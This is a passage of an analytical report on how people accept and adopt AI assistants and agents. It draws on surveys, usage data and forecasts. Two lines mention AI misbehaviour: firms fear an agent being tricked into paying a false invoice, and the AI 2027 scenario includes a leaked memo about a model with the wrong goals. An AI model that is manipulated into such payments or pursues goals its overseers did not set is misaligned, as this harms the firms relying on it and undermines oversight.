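Privacy conditions also strongly affected what people would accept. In the scenario study, 76.5 percent would let an autonomous home robot use and store their speech during a conversation if the data stayed on the device. Only 4.5 percent would let a remote-controlled robot film continuously and store the video in the cloud. For both speech and video, and for every type of storage, more people accepted the autonomous robot than the remote-controlled one. A human operator may therefore make a home robot less acceptable, although having a person approve an agent's work makes the agent more acceptable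 in an office.

### Why people with access abstain

In Gallup's February 2026 survey, 46 percent of employees who had AI tools at work but never used them said they preferred to keep working as they did. Ethical objections and privacy were each cited by 43 percent, and 39 percent did not think AI would be useful. The four shares add up to 171 percent, so these employees gave at least 1.7 reasons each on average.

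It is tempting to add privacy to ethics and conclude that 86 percent of abstainers have a social or moral objection. That would be correct only if nobody gave both reasons. If exactly the same people gave both, the answer would be 43 percent. In general, for two reasons with shares $p$ and $q$,

$$\max(p, q) \;\leq\; \text{share giving at least one} \;\leq\; \min(p + q,\, 100\%)$$

so the published figures allow anything from 43 to 86 percent.

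A forecaster needs to know what share of abstainers would start using AI if one of their reasons disappeared. Someone who objects only on ethical grounds might start if that worry went away, but someone who also finds AI useless would not. The share who object only on ethical grounds could be anywhere from 0 to 43 percent. Gallup could show the actual share by publishing how many people gave each combination of reasons.

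Even the combinations would depend on people describing their motives accurately. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that moral opponents of AI tend to talk about practical matters, so some employees who call AI useless may think it wrong. Others who are just comfortable with their routine may have ticked the ethical objection as well, because it sounds better than not having bothered to learn the tool.

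The reasons also influence each other. An employee who sees little use for AI has no motive to find out whether the company's tool keeps data safe, and may list privacy without having thought much about it. If a much better tool came out, both objections might disappear. An employee who works with patient records would have the same privacy objection whatever the tool could do.

### Concern since 2021

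Pew Research Center surveys have asked Americans whether the spread of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* reports that it was half of about 5,000 respondents in 2025.

Almost all the increase happened within eight months. Pew found 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and 52 percent in August 2023. Since then the figure has hardly moved, although AI has become far more capable and has been in the news constantly. The moral language in headlines also rose fastest in those first weeks, so both increases look more like a reaction to AI's sudden arrival than a growing backlash.

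By early 2026 about half of US adults used chatbots, but the share who were mainly concerned about AI was no lower than in 2023. People can worry about jobs, fake videos or superintelligence and still ask a chatbot for a recipe, because refusing to ask would do nothing about those worries. General concern may therefore predict what people would vote for better than it predicts what they will use.

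### What survey answers predict poorly

People find it hard to predict how they would treat a product that does not exist yet, as the contact-tracing apps showed. The better and cheaper AI that Friis and Riley ask respondents to imagine is much vaguer than a phone app. Respondents have not seen it make a mistake or replace a colleague, or had to call it about a bill, so they may overstate how readily they would accept it. They may also understate it, since someone who dislikes the idea of an AI lawyer has not been quoted a price for one.

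The wording of a question can matter more than what respondents know about AI. In Friis and Riley's survey, one sentence about quality and cost raised the share of occupations with majority support for automation by 28 percentage points. Asking about AI helping workers instead of replacing them made a difference of more than 60 points at AI's current abilities. Companies will choose their own words when they introduce agents, and a firm that calls its software an "assistant" when it does the whole job may meet much less opposition, at least until it lays people off.

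Asking the same people about present AI and then about future AI may also have exaggerated the rise, because repeating the first answer looks like ignoring the new information. Showing each version to a different random half of the sample would have avoided this, but would have needed many more respondents.

Attitudes may also change after people try the product. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate twelve of 100 uses of AI. People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable. The scenario study has a similar pattern. Average willingness to seek out an agent was 0.45 among the quarter of participants who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest and 0.72 among the quarter who rated it highest.

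Part of this difference must be selection, as with the riders of driverless cars, because people who like AI try it first. But Eriksson and colleagues offer some reason to think experience could change minds. They could very accurately predict how acceptable the public finds a use of AI from five perceived qualities: its risk, its benefit, and whether it is dishonest, is unnatural or makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Experienced users were more accepting because they perceived these qualities differently.

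Using an agent for a month could easily change someone's view of its risks and benefits, but it seems less likely to make them see an AI-written love letter as more honest. If the five qualities determine acceptance, first use should reduce resistance to an agent that books travel much more than resistance to one that writes condolences.

A clean test of whether using an agent changes people's opinions would be to give agents to a random half of a sample and ask everyone the same questions before and after. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed the same people again, up to 573 days later, but they tested whether earlier opinions predicted later use.

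## Measured use of AI assistants and agents

Most working-age Americans took up generative AI despite the doubts recorded in polls. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of people aged 18 to 64 who use it for any purpose at 45 percent in August 2024 and 62 percent in May 2026. Use on the job rose from 33 to 45 percent of workers over the same period, with a dip to 31 percent in late 2024, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). Both series come from the three economists' Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 people online every quarter.

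Adoption of AI at work has been speeding up. It rose by 4 percentage points in the year to August 2025 and by almost 8 in the next nine months, with no sign in these figures that it was close to a ceiling by May 2026. But Bick and colleagues found that people who already used AI at work had spent about the same average weekly hours on it since late 2024.

### What the surveys count

In February 2026, three surveys asked American workers about AI. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's results, and Gottfried and colleagues report Pew's.

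| Survey | What counts as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI at work, at least a few times a year | 50% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Generative AI for the job | 43% |
| Pew | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Gallup | AI at work, at least a few times a week | 28% |
| Gallup | AI at work, daily | 13% |

Most of the spread comes from how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with two emails last year counts as a user in the top row but not in the bottom two. The wording matters too, because Gallup asks about "AI" in general, while the economists define generative AI and give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples.

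People also use AI without thinking of it as AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results but only 49 percent used chatbots, so at least 11 percent read the summaries without using chatbots. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) describes a poll two weeks later in which half of adults had used "AI tools" in the past week alone.

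By August 2026, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent a few times a week and 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) reports a lower figure of 28 percent for at least weekly use, from another Gallup project. That project ran for two years, so some of the answers may be older. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three series on use at work, of which two rise and one, by Hartley and colleagues, falls. The two rising series are stronger evidence together, but a forecaster who relied on a single survey could get the direction wrong.

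OpenAI reported a far larger figure in September 2026, 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. Asking one question a week is enough to be counted, so the figure shows how widely ChatGPT has spread but is a poor measure of how much work it does.

### Faster than the PC, despite more worry

By August 2024, after about two years, generative AI had reached 39.5 percent of American adults, compared with 20 percent for the personal computer and the internet at a similar age, according to PYMNTS's *AI Being Embraced at Twice the Speed of Web and PCs*. The economists' current series has a higher figure for that month, so the gap may be wider. VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* reports that one in five blue-collar workers already used generative AI regularly on the job.

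The comparison reflects price more than acceptability. An early PC was a major purchase, and getting online required a PC and a phone line. A chatbot is free and runs on a phone that people already own. AI would probably have spread faster than the PC even if it had met much stronger social resistance.

Worry rose along with use. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27 percent. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. People who fear for their jobs may also have an extra reason to learn to use AI.

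### Widespread but shallow

To find out which work people use AI for, which national totals can't show, Bick and colleagues used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists about 2,000 detailed work activities. They asked workers for their occupation, showed them the ten activities rated most important for it in O*NET, and asked which ones they did. Workers did 4.7 of the ten on average. AI users then marked the activities for which they regularly used it. Nearly 14,000 workers took part in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

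The economists calculate one adoption rate for each occupation and one for each task. For example, 79 percent of software developers use AI at all in their job, and 61 percent of people who prepare research reports use AI to prepare them.

Adoption has been described as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only about one occupation in six has an adoption rate above 70 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a rate above 50 percent, and none exceeds 70 percent. In the equation from the first section, $a$ is the adoption rate for a task, so output depends on the low task rates rather than the higher occupation rates.

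An occupation can have a high rate although each of its tasks has a low one. Suppose a job has five tasks, and 30 percent of workers use AI for each. If different workers use it for different tasks, independently of each other, the share who use it for at least one is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

If the same 30 percent of people use AI for all their tasks, the share of tasks done with AI is 30 percent. A headline such as "four in five programmers use AI" can be true even if those programmers do most of their tasks without it.

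### Exposure against actual use

Some exposure scores predict AI adoption by occupation fairly well. Bick and colleagues rely most on scores from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. The version that assumes the most capable AI accounts for about half of the variation in adoption between occupations. A score by Felten and colleagues accounts for 53 percent, and some older scores account for almost none.

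The same scores account for only 8 or 9 percent of the variation in whether individual workers use AI. Even exact occupation accounts for less than 18 percent, so two insurance clerks often differ more in their AI use than the average clerk differs from the average engineer.

The economists also tested what predicts whether a worker uses AI for a specific task. The task accounts for 11 percent of the variation, and adding age, sex, race and education raises that to only 13 percent. Including the worker's identity raises it to 44 percent. Some of that increase may reflect how people fill in forms, since a worker who ticks boxes generously will look like a consistent user. But most of it probably reflects real differences between people, such as their skills, beliefs, managers and offices. Stigma could be one of those differences, but the survey did not measure it.

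### Where the prediction fails

Some occupations are a long way from the rate that their exposure score predicts:

| Occupation | Actual use | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
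| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Chance accounts for some of this. The economists include any occupation with at least 20 workers in the sample, and with 20 workers the margin of error is about 22 points either way. Occupations with unlucky samples will therefore always be overrepresented among the largest misses. The clerical jobs are more convincing as a group because so many of them miss in the same direction.

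Privacy rules seem to block tasks more than professions. They fit medical secretaries better than the other reasons the economists suspect, because these secretaries work largely with patient records and can do little without a patient's name. Special education teachers also hold very sensitive records, about children's disabilities, but they use AI at almost twice the predicted rate. They can plan a lesson without typing in a child's name. Privacy rules also can't explain why receptionists have the largest gap, since they often handle nothing more private than a visitor's name.

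Bick and colleagues also mention the consequences of errors, which may explain low use of AI in some medical tasks. Only 5 percent of people who prescribe treatments use AI to do so, compared with a predicted rate of about 26 percent. Use for legal research is higher than predicted, at 50 percent compared with 28, although judges have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented. The difference may be that a lawyer can look up a case before filing, while a doctor may learn that a prescription was wrong only when the patient gets worse.

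It is unclear whether social norms explain the gaps in use between occupations. If public disapproval determined use, special education should be near the bottom of the list, since Mun and colleagues' respondents were more doubtful about AI elementary school teachers than about AI in the other four professions. But that question was about replacing teachers, and teachers who use AI mostly do so alone at a desk. Receptionists, tellers and many medical secretaries work in front of the public, where a visitor could see them asking a chatbot. That fits a social explanation, but people at a front desk also do a lot of work that involves no writing.

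AI may simply help clerical workers less than the scores suggest. Kemp found that AI users in office and administrative support were more likely than those in professional jobs to say it had little or no effect on their productivity, or a negative one. These workers had tried AI, so their disappointment is hard to attribute to stigma.

Clerical workers also have less freedom to choose their tools. The economists note that workers in occupations that use AI more than predicted tend to have a lot of autonomy. Epoch AI found that 76 percent of employed AI users with a subscription from their employer used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38 percent of those on free versions. Some of the subscribers probably asked for the subscription because they already used AI heavily, but a receptionist whose employer provides nothing has a harder time starting to use AI at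 work.

Finally, where AI is forbidden, people have a reason to deny using it. Any medical secretaries who secretly paste text into ChatGPT have more to lose from admitting it than a chief executive does, even in an anonymous survey, so the true gap could be smaller than 44 points. I think lack of permission and modest usefulness explain most of the low use in clerical jobs, and that privacy rules are also important in jobs that consist of handling records.

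### Learning from experience

The economists themselves attribute the differences between workers to people learning to use AI on one task and then applying that skill to others. They test this explanation in three ways.

- Among current AI users, those who had used it for at least six months applied it to 0.43 more tasks than newcomers did, or about 9 percent of the average worker's list.
- People whose other tasks suit AI use it more for the task in question. Imagine two office managers, one of whom also prepares research reports, where AI is common, while the other arranges deliveries, where nobody in the sample uses it. The first is more likely to use AI for the scheduling that both do. A 10-point rise in use on someone's other tasks goes with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the remaining one.
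- Workers whose tasks lead them to use AI on the job are about 50 points more likely to use it at home.

Early adopters probably liked AI more to begin with, which weakens the six-month comparison. The other two tests are meant to avoid that problem by relying on how often other people use AI for a worker's tasks, a rate the worker did not choose. But a worker whose tasks suit AI also tends to have colleagues who use it. An office where everyone uses AI openly could raise use on every task without anyone learning anything, much as in Granovetter's model. Office norms are a weaker explanation for use at home, where no colleague is watching, though someone who comes to see AI as normal at work may also stop objecting to it in private.

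Both accounts predict that use will deepen with time, but they differ on what would speed it up. Training helps people who lack skill, while a manager who uses AI openly helps people who fear looking bad.

### Agents that browse and shop

Surveys are more useful than chat logs for measuring who uses AI, because chat logs leave out non-users. For agents, however, most of the available data comes from company logs. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, found little existing evidence on how common action-taking agents are.

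*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) separates what AI can do, what products make available, what workers use and what they delegate. On the first of these, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) estimate in *The Delegation Divide* that people could delegate at least part of the work to agents in 35.2 percent of the world's working time, but all of it in only 2.5 percent. Two language models produced the ratings behind these figures, so they are rough. If they are roughly right, agents working without any supervision could do only a small share of the world's work for now, even if nobody objected to them.

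Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can click, fill in forms, send emails and buy things. The data cover hundreds of millions of requests between July and October 2025. Personal use made up 55 percent of requests to the agent, professional use 30 percent and education 16 percent. People in digital technology were the largest group of adopters, at 28 percent. People who got the browser on its first day made nine times as many requests to the agent as those who joined when it opened to everyone, so the early figures reflect enthusiasts more than the public.

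Shopping accounted for 10 percent of requests. Searching for and filtering products was among the five most common tasks but buying them was not, which suggests that many people let the agent browse and then bought the products themselves. Five of the six researchers worked for Perplexity. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* criticizes the company's involvement in a later study, which compared only Perplexity's products.

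The most influential objection to Comet came from Amazon. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that the company threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Comet acts on its own once a user has started it, whereas ChatGPT's agent asks for approval before sensitive steps. Amazon was a third party, but it has lawyers and can block visitors to its site. Its motive was probably at least partly commercial, since an agent that goes straight to a product skips the advertisements.

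### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

The best evidence on agents at work comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with personal accounts, people with accounts from their organization, and OpenAI staff. It counts everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, up to June 2026.

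| Who | Used Codex | Codex's share of all text that the two products generated |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations' accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so these shares are surely higher by now. Every group had the same product, so differences in what the AI can do don't explain the gap. OpenAI's staff also had unlimited use, training sessions, colleagues whose use they could copy and an employer that wanted them to use it.

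In client organizations, Codex produced only 1.9 percent of the average legal worker's AI text, compared with 26.8 percent for the average engineer. Legal staff at OpenAI barely used it in January 2026, but in departments like theirs, Codex's share of AI text reached about 20 percent by early April and 75 percent a month later. Neither professional pride nor bar rules held OpenAI's lawyers back for long, though they differ from many other lawyers in having no outside clients.

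The comparison allows a rough estimate of how much client objections could matter. By June, Codex's share was above 90 percent in almost every OpenAI department. If legal was one of them, engineers elsewhere were at least 63 points behind their OpenAI counterparts, and lawyers elsewhere at least 88. Few outsiders care how an engineer writes code, so most of the engineers' gap must come from permissions, cost, habit and rival products such as Claude Code, which the data don't cover. If those factors hold back lawyers equally, about 25 points remain for factors specific to law. Client objections would explain only part of that remainder, along with confidentiality and the fact that OpenAI designed Codex for programmers.

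### Firms that let agents look but not act

Large companies use AI widely but restrict what agents can do. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Every wholesaler, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms limited agents to looking up information. No firm let an agent act entirely on its own. Only 5 percent of retailers let agents act with a person's approval, and 15 percent of construction firms gave agents no access.

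All these percentages are multiples of five, so there were probably about 20 firms in each industry, and the 5 percent is a single retailer. The survey also left out software companies and banks, where agents may have more freedom. But the wholesalers' answers are hard to dismiss, because they used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, more than either of the other two industries, and were the most likely to want partly autonomous AI within five years. Their customers are mostly other businesses, which seem less likely than shoppers to find an agent improper, so wholesalers should have been the most relaxed if fear of customers' disapproval set the limits.

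The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports on a survey of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026. Firms in most of these countries expected their use of generative AI to fall over the next three years while other kinds of AI spread. The summary gives no reasons, but some executives may be disappointed with chatbots, and others may have considered agents a separate category.

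### Reliability, security, cost or norms?

Agents are used most in work where few outsiders can object. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code its staff contributed in September. Use is lower in jobs that deal with the public, such as customer service, where only 30 percent of workers use generative AI at all. That figure comes from a survey of people who still have the job, so it misses any workers whom agents have replaced, such as call center staff.

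Code has advantages besides the absence of objectors that may help explain the difference. Programmers can test it and undo a bad change before any customer sees it, while a wrong refund or a rude reply reaches the customer at once. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that people who use AI for coding and automation describe the largest productivity gains.

Reliability therefore explains a lot of the resistance to AI agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try two commercial agents on the kinds of tasks that companies advertise. The participants were impressed but ran into serious difficulties, partly because the agents could not do what people assumed they could. Agents have improved a great deal since, and this performance-based resistance has faded quickly. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share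 of individual Codex users who gave it at least one job that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026.

Cost seems to be a minor obstacle by comparison. OpenAI opened Codex to free accounts in early 2026, yet in June fewer than 1 percent of personal users were using it. Companies with a billion dollars in revenue can afford agents but still don't let them act. The time staff spend learning to use agents and checking their work probably costs more than the software.

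Concerns about security and liability fit the look-up rule best. An agent that can only read may still expose confidential data, so a firm that worried mainly about privacy would restrict reading too, as the 15 percent of construction firms did. The rest seem to worry more about damage, such as an agent being tricked into paying a false invoice.

Norms are the hardest explanation to test because none of these datasets records whether people objected to the use of AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) provides the closest evidence. The 289 Americans it surveyed would let AI do large parts of a task if a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Firms' rules look similar, and customers with that preference would approve of them. But people who trusted AI more wanted to automate more, so part of the preference should weaken as agents prove reliable. People who feared losing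 personal fulfillment wanted less automation, and more accurate agents would not address that fear.

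## What impact forecasts assumed about adoption, and how they have fared

Most forecasters expected AI to spread more slowly than it did. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most members of a forecasting panel thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7 percent. Norms and stigma could still have slowed adoption, because AI also improved much faster than most forecasters expected, so adoption could beat the forecasts and still lag behind what the technology allowed. Testing this requires knowing what the forecasters assumed about adoption, which many never wrote down.

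### What forecasters assumed

The best-known exposure estimate leaves adoption out. *The Future of Employment* (working paper 2013, journal article 2017), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated the probability that computers could do each of 702 occupations. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers judged some occupations by hand, and a statistical model extended those judgments to the rest. The paper classed about 47 percent of US jobs as high-risk, meaning a probability above 70 percent. Frey and Osborne did not forecast how many of these jobs would disappear. They warned that cheap labor, regulation and political activism could slow automation, but the 47 percent estimate does not account for these factors.

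Frey and Osborne's method includes "social intelligence", meaning skills such as persuasion and negotiation, as one of three things that were hard for computers. This is a capability, though it is easy to confuse with social acceptability. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a University of Geneva study in which several chatbots scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56 percent. By Frey and Osborne's logic, a therapist's job should now look much less safe from automation. Friis and Riley's respondents still put therapists among the jobs that AI should not take, however well it performs.

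The economist Daron Acemoglu added cost, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, as exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years. With average savings of 14.4 percent on these tasks, productivity would rise over the decade by

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.66\%$$

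This calculation assumes that firms adopt AI wherever it saves money, and it has no term for customers or employees who object. If objections blocked a quarter of the profitable uses, the gain would drop to about 0.5 percent. But the 23 percent figure comes from research on computer vision, which is a rough guide to chatbots, so the error in the cost estimate may well be larger than the error from leaving out objections.

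The McKinsey Global Institute's 2017 report *A Future That Works* lists five influences on the speed of automation: whether the technology works, what it costs to develop and install, the supply and price of labor, the economic benefits, and regulatory and social acceptance. The model does not quantify social acceptance separately. It projects adoption with S-curves based on earlier technologies, which took roughly eight to 28 years to go from first sale to near-peak adoption, so the curves already include an average amount of public resistance. McKinsey concluded that half of all work activities could be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years. If social norms delayed AI agents by five years, the delay would be undetectable within a range that wide.

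### Hostility in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depicts deployment and public hostility month by month, up to the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Resistance first appears in a footnote about the personal assistants of 2025, where most users are initially "reluctant to allow purchases without oversight". In the scenario, this resistance is performance-based, and it fades as the agents get more reliable and small automatic purchases gradually become normal.

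Hostility grows without much effect on deployment. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 60 percent of the public disapprove of the leading AI company and 25 percent approve, yet it releases a cheap new model and startups rush to build on it. The White House knows AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, but it keeps racing China. Public anger changes the plot only in October 2027, after someone leaks a memo about a model with the wrong goals and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company.

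People in the scenario dislike AI but use it anyway, much as surveys and usage data showed Americans doing in early 2026. Slow deployment in the scenario has ordinary causes, such as the bureaucracy and procurement rules that delay AI integration at the Department of Defense.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since removed such brakes from its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that their dates are now conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible", for instance without a government slowdown. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters were not allowing for them.

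Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" is November 2027. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The date is a capability forecast about one company that is very willing to adopt AI. Using it as the date when banks or hospitals will replace their programmers assumes that they will adopt the technology without delay.

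### Automation risk and actual jobs

Frey and Osborne expected automation to take perhaps a decade or two, so some of the time is up. Broady and Dunson work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and with Barr they compared the 2013 scores with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024. They matched 70 occupations:

| Frey and Osborne's score | Occupations | Average change in jobs | Average change in wages |
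|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (0.70 or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate risk (0.30 to 0.70) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low risk (under 0.30) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

Occupations with low automation scores did better, as expected, but the moderate group lost more employment than the high-risk group. That difference comes from one tiny occupation, because the averages count every occupation equally. The number of people working as models, to whom Frey and Osborne gave a 98 percent chance of automation, rose by 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk group lost about 6 percent, the same as the moderate group.

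The 70 occupations in the sample come from lists of the jobs to which Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was most and least applicable in 2024, so the many jobs in between are missing. The five years studied include the pandemic and end before agents were very useful. Employment in the jobs where Copilot was most applicable rose by 4 percent over the period, which Broady and colleagues take as a sign that AI was helping workers more than replacing them. It could equally mean that few employers had done much with AI yet.

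Fifteen of the 36 high-risk occupations did not shrink. Most of those are manual, such as roofer, cement mason and highway maintenance worker, and more likely held up because robots still couldn't do the work cheaply than because customers preferred people. Customers' preferences may have protected three of the fifteen, restaurant host, sales representative and model, in which the worker meets the public or is on show. But restaurants and fashion shoots were also recovering from the pandemic, which could explain why hosts and models did not decline.

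Job counts could not settle the matter even with a better sample, because employment also depends on how much customers buy. An industry can automate heavily, cut its prices, sell more and end up hiring. It can also lose jobs for reasons unrelated to automation. Telemarketing lost 51 percent of its jobs, but probably not because the public liked robot callers.

### Revenue beat the forecasts

Of the forecasts that proved too low, those about revenue missed by the most. The table gives annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

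| Who forecast | What | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 421 survey respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027 | Largest company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

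Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd isn't a neutral scorer, because he was among the forecasters and has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI could come by 2030, but he reports his own misses. He thinks he may have been too optimistic on only one forecast, a median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

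The 421 survey respondents are the most informative about adoption because they were roughly right about capability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. They expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7 percent. They expected 88 percent on a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model scored 80.9 percent. They greatly underestimated AI's score only on a cybersecurity test. Yet they underestimated revenue by almost half, so they seem to have predicted the models' abilities well but misjudged how much people would pay for them.

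Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still more than $11 billion too low.

These forecasters were an unusual group. The organizers recruited them mainly through posts on X and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If even they expected too little revenue, the constraints on spending in 2025 were weaker than almost anyone had assumed.

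### What revenue measures

Revenue is a good record of what customers are willing to pay for, and no survey respondent's embarrassment can distort it. It is a poor measure of how many people use AI or for how much of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $100 billion in July 2026. Over nearly the same period, the share of American workers who used generative AI on the job rose from 31 to 45 percent. If revenue had come only from those workers, spending per user would have multiplied by

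$$\frac{100 / 6.4}{45 / 31} \approx 11$$

The comparison is crude, because much of the revenue comes from abroad and from personal use. But users' weekly hours with AI barely changed, so most of the growth must have come from something other than ordinary office workers getting more comfortable with chatbots. Programmers are an obvious candidate, because an engineer who runs several agents all day can cost an employer far more in AI fees than a receptionist with a chatbot subscription. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, after its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

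A few occupations where outsiders rarely object could produce a boom in revenue from AI agents while tasks in other occupations stayed mostly unchanged. An investor would have been right to be optimistic, but someone who used the same revenue chart to forecast the effect on clerical work could have been years too early.

Falling prices create the opposite error. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability drops about fiftyfold a year. A company that did the same work with AI in 2026 as in 2025 might therefore pay much less, and its use of AI would seem to have collapsed if measured by spending.

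The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to predict capability. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relates the leading company's revenue to an index of AI ability and extrapolates to the revenue an Automated Coder might bring in. Each 15-point gain on the index has coincided with a tenfold rise in revenue. The update acknowledges that profit margins and the share of computing power used to serve customers also affect revenue. Social resistance would too. If customer complaints led firms to cancel their agents, revenue would stall and this method would give a later date for the Automated Coder, even if the technology kept improving at the same pace.

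### Right about the technology, wrong about society

According to the introduction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" has "aged remarkably well". Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology, calling those predictions eerily accurate. But they report in *AI as Normal Technology* that the predictions about social effects did not even get the direction right overall, and that Kokotajlo conceded this to one of them on a podcast. They conclude that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society.

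The gradings of *AI 2027* can't test that conclusion well, because they mostly measure the technology. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a milestone due 13 months after publication would have taken 20. By August it estimated 70 to 90 percent. Of the 15 predictions behind the February figure, seven were about computing power. Others covered test scores, the speed at which AI helps programmers, revenue and company valuations. Revenue and perhaps valuations depend on adoption. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months late. The group graded its own predictions, though it published a spreadsheet of all of them.

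It graded one prediction about adoption in words. The scenario predicted that personal assistants would struggle to gain widespread use in 2025, and they did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more hopeful that agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that tracks high-profile public predictions, counts his as a miss. Of the five forecasts it has settled, the only hit is about capability, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But high-profile predictions tend to be extreme, and five are far too few to estimate a success rate.

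One of the site's misses shows how much a verdict can depend on the deadline. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, so at his own company the prediction came true at most about a year late, which is within Todd's allowance for company leaders. Whether it comes true in the rest of the economy depends on thousands of firms with security reviews and cautious managers.

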